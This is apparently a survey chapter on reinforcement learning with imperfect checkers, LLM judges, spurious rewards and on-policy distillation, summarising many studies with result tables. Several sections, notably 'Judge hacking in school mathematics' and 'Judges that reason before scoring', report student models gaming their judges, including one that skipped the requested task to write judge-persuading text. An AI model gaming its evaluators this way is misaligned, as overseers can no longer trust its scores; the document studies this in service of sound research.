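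Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, such as a word or a format, so the student can learn to trigger or avoid it. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimals and planted different errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Without planted errors, the models' accuracy reached about 86%.

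| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at about 64% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls below 1% |

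The two words had different effects because the student put "Certainly" in front of sound arithmetic, while "python" led it to write code and invent the output. A false acceptance does most harm when the student already produces the accepted pattern fairly often and that pattern tends to come with wrong answers. The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the harm. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

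Egashira and colleagues also tried mixing in a perfect checker. Using it at one step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

Reinforcement learning can also make repeated errors worse than the 63% in the example. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO eventually concentrates on whichever accepted solution was most common at the start. If the coach always accepts a particular wrong answer, training treats it as correct. The student may end up always right on some questions and always wrong on others.

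A real coach probably makes both random and repeated errors. Its verdict on the same answer may vary from one reading to the next, but its misconceptions stay the same. Using several coaches may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own accepted answers, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Repeated errors would produce this pattern, although the team suggests the cause was a loss of variety in the answers.

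The coach's error rates can also change as the student improves. In another study in the survey, a judge that was not given the correct answers accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. If the coach in the example came to accept 83% of wrong answers and still accepted 80% of right ones, its verdicts would become slightly misleading. The same judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

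### Attempts that never succeed

The odds formula gives no improvement when the odds start at zero, but scoring partial progress can help. Suppose a solution needs four steps and the student has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will complete all four in only one attempt out of 10,000, so it would almost never receive a reward for the final answer. But it gets the first step right in one attempt out of ten, so a coach that scores each step can reinforce that step first. More attempts will then get the first two steps right.

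In Jayadas and colleagues' search experiments, the partial credit came from comparing answers with the known correct one. A coach without that answer must rely on its own judgment and may reward an approach that looks promising but fails.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

A judge can rank every answer correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the student's likely answers are:

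reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

They prove that the minimum time needed to improve by a fixed amount is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum becomes ten times longer.

To test the idea, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used a strong scoring model as a stand-in for the true reward. They also made a version of the scoring model that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together.

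| Scorer | Pairs of the student's answers ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward with compressed scores | 100% | 0.11 |
| Five imperfect scorers | 59% to 66% | 0.31 to 0.63 |

The student improved more slowly with the compressed scores than with less accurate scorers. In the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect scorer worked better than the true reward. Accuracy mattered more later, because long training on an imperfect scorer made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

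GRPO partly avoids the problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Four attempts scored 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 get the same advantages as four scored 8, 4, 4 and 0. But if the coach's scores vary randomly by half a point, that noise will be larger than the real differences. A coach restricted to whole numbers might give all four attempts a 7, and the student would learn nothing from them.

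Reward variance also depends on the student. A scorer may give clearly different scores to one student's answers but almost identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best scorer differed from one student to another, so the most accurate scorer is not necessarily the best one for a given student.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a student to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable at problems it already solves occasionally. Most of their experiments base the reward on correct answers or automatic tests, so the results show what is possible with better feedback than a coach can usually give.

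*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points when both models had 128 attempts per problem. The team read the reasoning behind some of the rare correct answers and found most of it valid, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but lost some rare ones. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger teacher stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts.

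Later work supports much of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 problems that a small model failed at first but solved after brief training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though the paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models and divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, which Yang calls reach, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the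 change. This makes it more likely that the MAPPA mathematics team, which also had a 4,000-token limit, improved largely by learning to finish.

Other experiments have found larger extensions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final symbol. The hardest test problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within 256 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. Its training included no problems this hard, so practice on easier problems had given it a method for harder ones.

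The team found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits. It also applied a shortcut that its training had never required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits. But the token limit made the problems hard, so Yang would probably count much of this gain as finishing. The shortcuts were still new in practice, since the starting models almost never completed a solution with them.

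*AuXSpec* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the model solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% afterwards. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. This is the opposite of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, although more attempts might have narrowed the difference. A token limit is not the obvious explanation for the result.

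The results may differ because the models started with different skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that a model can learn a task it has never completed, provided it has the component skills and can learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve problems with three to five parts, but only when the model had already seen two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, even though it could do each part separately. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise found that their model learned shortcuts only if its earlier training contained enough consecutive simplifications. The same proportion of simplifications scattered among other steps was not enough.

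A teacher can also supply the missing step directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a student model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained the student on teacher-written reasoning for 20 of these problems, then with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. A coach that only scores attempts can't provide this reasoning, and a teacher that can't solve the problem would need help to write it, such as the correct answer.

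## Experiments on training with a judge's scores

In theory, a judge's scores can raise a student above the judge's own level if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Several studies from 2026 measured the gains from training small models on a judge's scores. In two of them, students learned almost nothing from the judge about which answers to new questions were right. Others report clear gains, but some of these used more ground truth in training or had another model mark the final test.

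### What a judge's knowledge adds

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A student earned 1 point for an answer that the grader accepted, 0 for one that it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. The main experiments were 814 GRPO runs, most with 750 training questions and about 750 separate test questions.

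Three graders had good information about which answers were correct: the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (a far stronger model than the students), and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge that saw the correct answer. Five judges of roughly the students' size, including the same Qwen model, did not see the correct answer and estimated the probability that the student was right.

At its default threshold, the Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained students' answers, including many wrong ones, and its students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers. The table shows results for the Llama student on PopQA, one of three sets of questions. A student that always answers correctly scores 100, and one that always abstains scores 50. The last column covers capitals that the student knew before training.

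| Grader used in training | Score on new questions | Capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge that sees the correct answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Student's own majority vote | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
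| Qwen judge, accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

Training on the answer key raised the score by 3 points. The untrained student could do as well by sampling 32 answers to each question and abstaining where they agreed least. Yue and Vance made this rule abstain exactly as often as each trained student. Averaged over both students and all three sets of questions, students trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Sonnet's students scored 0.3 points above it, and the students of the judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 point above it, but both of these differences could be due to chance. Training had mostly taught the students to do in one attempt what they could already do in 32, so they needed less compute to answer but gained no new knowledge.

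Following each new question through training shows the same result. Students trained with the three well-informed graders changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Students trained on their own majority vote, which contains no outside knowledge, also made some of these changes. Subtracting those changes leaves about one extra corrected answer per hundred questions.

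The judges' mistakes about single answers did not spread to new questions either. If a judge accepted a wrong answer, the student often memorised it for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but the difference was only 3 points on new questions.

Factual questions may be an especially hard test of whether knowledge passes to the student, because knowing one country's capital does not help the student name another's. A coach might pass on more by teaching a method that applies to many problems, such as how to solve equations. Yue and Vance did find that general habits carried over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the student gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. The students also trained under a strong KL penalty (β = 0.2, compared with 0.01 in MAPPA), which limited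 how much they could change.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Doubts about a whole category of questions did spread. Before training, the Llama student knew the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states on a test list, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with the strictest Qwen judge, it refused to name 98% of those capitals, although none had appeared in its training. It still answered almost every question about the capitals of present-day countries.

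The cause was a handful of training questions about the capitals of former states. The student answered twelve of them correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. At this level of strictness, the judge accepted only answers that it rated above 98%, and it was slightly less confident about former states. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic. The student therefore learned to say "I don't know" to questions of that kind.

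Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Their grader accepted as many answers overall as the answer key does. Llama students refused 5% of the former-state capitals they had known when it accepted all twelve (0% to 13% across three runs), and 90% when it rejected all twelve (79% to 100% across three runs). With a much stricter grader, rejecting only four of the twelve raised the refusal rate from 31% to 85%.

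The students had not forgotten the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama student trained with the strictest Qwen judge gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused. The effect also appeared with questions about which country a place is in. It depends partly on students being able to abstain, so it may not apply directly to the MAPPA coach, which favoured regression tasks but gave its agents no reward for declining a task.

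Ordinary measurements would miss the damage. Students trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, and students whose grader rejected right answers at random withheld 26.6 at the same overall rate of abstention. The judges had changed which questions the students refused, which an average over all questions does not show. In the experiment with twelve changed verdicts, the students abstained on 8% of ordinary test questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them, so a comparison based only on abstention would favour the students that had lost the category.

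A jury of judges did not solve the problem because the judges often rejected the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. Students trained with this jury then refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a more lenient jury might do less harm, but Yue and Vance did not train students with one.

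### The student's own vote as a grader

Yue and Vance got better results by removing the judge. Before training, they had the student answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they treated the shared answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

Students trained this way scored only 0.2 points lower than students trained on the answer key, averaged over both students and all sets of questions. They refused to give 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% under the strictest Qwen judge. The vote reflects only the student's own uncertainty about former states, so training on it adds much less doubt about the category as a whole.

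The method fails when a student is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, the Qwen student's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. A threshold of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the student finished 3.4 points below one trained on the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 eliminated the difference, but choosing the threshold requires some questions with known answers.

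More knowledgeable judges still produced better students. Students trained on Sonnet's scores did 2.0 points better than those trained on their own vote, and students trained by the judge that saw the correct answers did 3.1 points better. But a judge of the student's own size that doesn't see the correct answers is worth using only if it produces better students than this simple vote does.

### Judge hacking in school mathematics

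The second negative result comes from mathematics, where a student could in principle learn a general method. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using twelve student-judge pairings. Each judge received the problem and the student's solution but not the correct answer, and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Training used no KL penalty.

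The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller student, which solved 33% of the test problems before training. A judge's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

| Judge | AUC before training | Test solutions accepted, before and after | Student's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
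| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

The judges accepted more and more solutions while the student's accuracy stayed level or fell. Across all twelve pairings, the largest average gain at any point in training was 3.7 points. That is about one standard error on a test of 200 problems, and the highest of more than 20 measurements in its pairing. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, with an ordinary error. The strongest judge accepted one in which the student correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

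For comparison, Wang trained the same students by rewarding correct answers. The larger student gained 5.4 points on 500 test problems, so the judges' scores caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller student gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. For that student, 150 steps may have been too few to produce a clear gain even with a perfect judge.

The training scores could easily have been misleading. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points for the smaller student and 23 for the larger, but accuracy on greedy answers, which take the most probable token at every step, did not detectably change. The students had learned to give their most probable answer more consistently. Early training on correct answers had the same effect.

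### Judge quality and the gap between judge and student

Wang tested the theory that a judge takes longer to hack when it is much more capable than the student, using pairings in which the weaker judge had the larger gap over its student. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap over its 0.5-billion-parameter student than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter student, but it began to fail about 2.6 times sooner.

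Judge quality, measured by AUC, predicted the final depth of hacking better than the gap did. Over the twelve pairings, the rank correlation with final depth was −0.69 for AUC and −0.30 for the gap, and the correlation for the gap could be zero. Neither measure clearly predicted when hacking would begin. Twelve pairings that share students and judges are too few to establish that quality matters more than the gap. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its student, so the results provide little evidence about weak judges of strong students.

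Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same model family, but size did not predict how easily judges from different families were fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Qwen came to accept 37% of the wrong solutions it had at first rejected, Llama 67% and OLMo 85%. Wang also used the early results to choose a more complicated predictor, but it did no better than AUC on three new judges.

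Small differences in a judge's measured accuracy can be even less informative. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students on open-ended medical and scientific questions, comparing judges that answered true or false on each marking criterion with judges that gave a rating from 0 to 10. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings led to better students in 7 of 8 comparisons, even though they made the judge's decisions less accurate. This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO could learn from more groups of attempts. Most of the improvements were small, and a larger model marked the final answers.

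### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general instructions, such as writing an essay, which have no single correct answer. A 120-billion-parameter model served as the gold-standard judge. The researchers trained smaller judges to agree with it, used those judges to train students of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

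| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Student's gold-standard score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| The same, with marking criteria from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning first copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Rises |
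| 8 billion, reasoning first copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Rises |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict whether it would work for training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges did, but the models trained on its scores learned to exploit it. The successful judges had all learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped.

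But the success was misleading. When the researchers read over a hundred outputs from a Llama student with high gold-standard scores, they found that it had learned to avoid the requested task and write text that persuaded judges to approve. The trick still worked on the gold-standard judge after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. On a popular creative writing test marked by GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

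The smaller judges may have copied the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A student that learned to exploit those weaknesses would then also get high scores for bad work from the gold-standard judge. This resembles the spread of doubts about former states, except that here the weakness led judges to accept bad work instead of rejecting good work. If the training judge learned from a stronger model, a high score from that model is therefore weak evidence that the student has improved.

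### Studies in which a judge's scores helped

Training with a judge doesn't always end in hacking. Shen and colleagues trained Galactica-125M (125 million parameters) on yes-or-no scores from Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters). It reached 33.1% on GSM8K, compared with 30.5% when trained on correct answers.

The run that used the judge's scores did better, but it had about 385,000 questions without correct answers to practise on, while the other run had about 7,400 questions with them. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the larger set and trained the student on those answers, it reached 36.0%, even though some of the answers were wrong. The judge's scores were therefore better than a small set of correct answers but worse than a large set of imperfect ones. Adding a second scoring model, which earlier researchers had trained specifically for GSM8K, raised the result to 40.7%. The student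 had also studied worked solutions to GSM8K problems before any of these runs, so the process as a whole did use ground truth.

The comparison on competition mathematics is fairer because the second and third rows of the next table use the same 919 problems. The student was Qwen3-0.6B and the judge had 9 billion parameters. Each figure is the average accuracy over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems.

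| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Correct answers | 10.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% |
| Judge's scores, same problems | 12.0% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| Judge's scores, 14,110 more problems | 15.5% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Judge's scores and correct answers | 16.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |

On the same problems, rewarding the model with the judge's scores worked slightly better than rewarding it for correct answers. This is possible because a judge can still score some attempts higher than others when all of them are wrong. The differences are small enough that a different set of 30 problems could change them. The clearest gains came from adding problems and from combining the two kinds of reward, with correct answers given only a tenth of the weight.

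Correct answers also kept the training stable. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, the judge's scores alone raised Galactica-125M's accuracy to 44.5%, compared with 40.1% for training on correct answers. But when a second small student, CodeGen-350M, trained with the same judge, its accuracy fell sharply while its rewards stayed high. Adding correct answers prevented this.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using a frozen copy of the student model, taken before training, as the judge. The copy checks each answer against a list of criteria for that question, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular risk. The method then calculates how much each token contributed to the verdict and divides the reward accordingly, which gives the student more detailed feedback than a single score.

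A student with 1.5 billion parameters improved its average score on four sets of medical and scientific questions from 34.3 to 44.6 out of 100. Replacing the frozen copy with a judge 20 times larger, at 30 billion parameters, raised the average only to 45.3.

By the definition used so far, this student surpassed its teacher, because the teacher was a copy of the student's starting model. But the judge, unlike the student, was given criteria listing what a good answer to each question should contain, so it only had to check whether those points were present. A fairer comparison would give the starting model the same criteria when it writes its answers. The final marks also came from a language model using the same kind of criteria, not from ground truth. A second model gave similar results, which makes a quirk of one marker less likely, but both could share the same weaknesses. On GPQA-Diamond,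 a test of scientific questions with known answers, a model trained with Grad2Reward scored 26.1%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

### Rewards that contain no information

Some models improve even when their rewards carry no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

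| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | +24.1 |
| Any answer, by the toss of a coin | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect was largely specific to Qwen models, as Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, rewards based on anything other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

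Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already tended to write Python code in its solutions, without running it. Before training, it did this in 65% of solutions, and those were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to more than 90%. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace this to GRPO's limit on each update, which can favour behaviour that is already common. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops its increases. The limit restricts decreases for both tokens. Random increases and decreases therefore don't fully cancel, and the common token tends to become more likely.

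Later researchers dispute this account, and Gupta and Joshi describe two alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other work finds the effect of the update limit too small to teach anything and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the limit as mainly changing how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the prompt also matters. When an OLMo model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first.

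The size of the original gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised measurements and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat a better prompt alone. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score depends heavily on the prompt, so a different prompt might have produced some of the 21.4-point gain without training.

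These results make a random-reward run a useful control for any claim about coaching, especially on Qwen models and older tests. The MAPPA mathematics teams all started from Qwen-based models. Comparing their test results before and after training shows how much they improved, but only a run with random rewards could show how much of that improvement depended on the coach's scores.

### Why the results differ

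Wang's results conflict most sharply with those of Shen and colleagues, since both trained small models on school mathematics. Their judges were about equally good at ranking solutions. Wang's best judge had an AUC of 0.885, and Shen and colleagues' judge, Qwen3-8B, ranked the correct solution higher in 88% of the pairs tested.

The students and their training differed more. Wang's students had less to gain, since even correct answers improved them by only 2 to 5 points. They also saw at most about 2,000 training problems, while Shen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands available. Shen and colleagues' GSM8K solutions were Python programs, so the computer did the arithmetic. This avoids most arithmetic slips, which made up about a quarter of the accepted mistakes that Wang classified. Shen and colleagues also used a KL penalty. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is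 unclear which mattered most.

The size of the student relative to the judge may also matter. Galactica-125M was 64 times smaller than its judge, which could already do much that the student could not. When Shen and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter student, adding the judge's scores to correct answers raised its accuracy only from 69.1% to 70.4%. Yue and Vance found little transfer when students and judges were similar in size, although the far stronger Sonnet did only slightly better. Qwen3-8B almost certainly solves far more of GSM8K than the 40.7% that its best small student reached, so these gains do not show that a judge can teach what it cannot do itself.

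Whether the same training looks like a success can also depend on how the student is measured. Shen and colleagues average 32 sampled attempts in their AIME results, so a student that only learned to give its most probable answer more often would appear to improve. It would not appear to improve on Wang's greedy test. After training on the answer key, Yue and Vance's Qwen student scored 6.1 points higher on PopQA than the untrained student did with a single answer, but no higher than the untrained student did with a vote over 32 answers.

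## Experiments on copying a teacher's token probabilities

On-policy distillation corrects the student at every token, so it could teach much more than a judge's single score. But each correction is meant to make the student more like the teacher, so perfect training would produce a copy of the teacher with the same accuracy. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires, and which kinds of ability it acquires.

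### One round of on-policy distillation

In the recipe that Thinking Machines Lab published, one round has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. The teacher reads the answer once, without writing anything, and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. For each token, the training program computes a reward from the two models' probabilities.
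4. The program updates the student by reinforcement learning, using these rewards as the advantages.

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

This is the usual KL penalty with the teacher in place of the starting model and no score to balance it.

Each reward affects only its own token, so the student doesn't have to finish an answer to learn from it, which saves compute. Thinking Machines Lab also tried counting the rewards of later tokens and saw no benefit.

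### Reverse and forward KL

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Forward KL swaps the two models. Both sums run over every possible next token:

reverse KL = sum of student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

forward KL = sum of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

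Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Reverse KL weights each disagreement by the student's probability, and forward KL weights it by the teacher's. Supervised fine-tuning on teacher-generated text amounts to minimising forward KL.

Suppose the next token can only be "8" or "0". The teacher knows that "8" is right, while the student is almost sure of "0":

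| | "8" | "0" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Student's probability | 0.001 | 0.999 |

reverse KL = 0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.9) + 0.999 × log(0.999 / 0.1) = 2.29

forward KL = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.999) = 5.89

The two losses differ much more in how strongly they push the student to change. A language model computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Forward KL pushes up the raw score of "8" with a strength of about 0.9, compared with about 0.009 for reverse KL. Reverse KL pushes less because it weights each token by the student's own probability, and the student almost never writes "8".

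Forward and reverse KL also treat variety differently. If the teacher divides its probability equally between two good wordings, a student that always uses the first has a reverse KL of only about 0.69, but forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for the second wording approaches zero. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes students' answers less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. They add forward KL at those points.

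### Invented facts and invented skills

Ordinary tests rarely show whether a student has learned new facts or better reasoning, because most questions need both. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used an artificial task to separate the two.

The facts are 25 lookup tables. Each table assigns a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so a model has to memorise the entries. The model applies a table to two four-digit numbers one position at a time. For example, one table turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025, because its entries for (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 8) are 9, 0, 2 and 5. Each question gives the table's name but not its entries.

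The skill is combining several lookups in the right order. With ∘ standing for a lookup, a three-step problem can be a chain or a tree:

chain: ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d

tree: (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d)

In a chain, each step uses the result just before it, while in a tree the model has to work out the second bracket and then go back to the result of the first. The real problems had seven steps, and the models wrote out each one.

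The students were four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, which had learned 20 of the tables and could solve chains. Their teachers began as copies of them. One teacher then learned the other five tables, while another learned to solve trees that used only the 20 familiar tables. Each teacher scored at least 97.8% on what it had been taught and stayed near zero on what it had not. A control teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. Tang and Yang then trained the students with reverse KL and averaged the results over the four models:

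| Teacher's extra ability | Test | Control student | Distilled student | Distilled student, best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving trees | Trees of new shapes | 0.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Five new tables | One lookup in a new table | 0.03% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Five new tables | Seven lookups in new tables | – | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Neither the teacher nor the students had trained on the new tree shapes, so the students had learned a general procedure. Training on new tables mostly failed, although one model, Gemma-2-2B, reached 33% on single lookups. Consistent with this, Tang and Yang found that a student taught by the teacher with the new tables wrote the steps in the right order but with wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135.

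On trees, distillation taught the students to solve problems they had almost never solved before, not just to be more reliable at those they already solved occasionally. Before distillation, Qwen3-4B solved only 1.5% of trees even with 32 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved 77% of trees of new shapes on the first attempt. This worked because the teacher's probabilities, like a coach's scores for single steps, can correct each choice separately even when the student almost never completes a whole problem.

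However, the conditions were favourable. The teacher and student were the same size and had nearly the same training, so the student certainly had the capacity to represent what the teacher had learned. Tang and Yang also used only one random seed.

### What forward KL changed

Tang and Yang next varied the loss and the source of the text independently, using Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. The table shows accuracy on single lookups in the new tables:

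| Training text | Loss | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | Reverse KL | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Student's own | Forward KL | 54.1% | 94.1% |
| Teacher's | Forward KL | 54.1% | 93.0% |

With forward KL instead, Gemma-2-2B learned most of the missing facts and Qwen3-4B learned about half. Who had written the text made almost no difference for facts but mattered more for trees. There, students that practised on their own text gave correct solutions a higher probability in all four comparisons and were more accurate in three. Qwen3-4B learned to solve trees about as well with forward KL as with reverse KL, and a loss that mixes the two did better than either, with 64.3% on new facts and 86.4% on trees.

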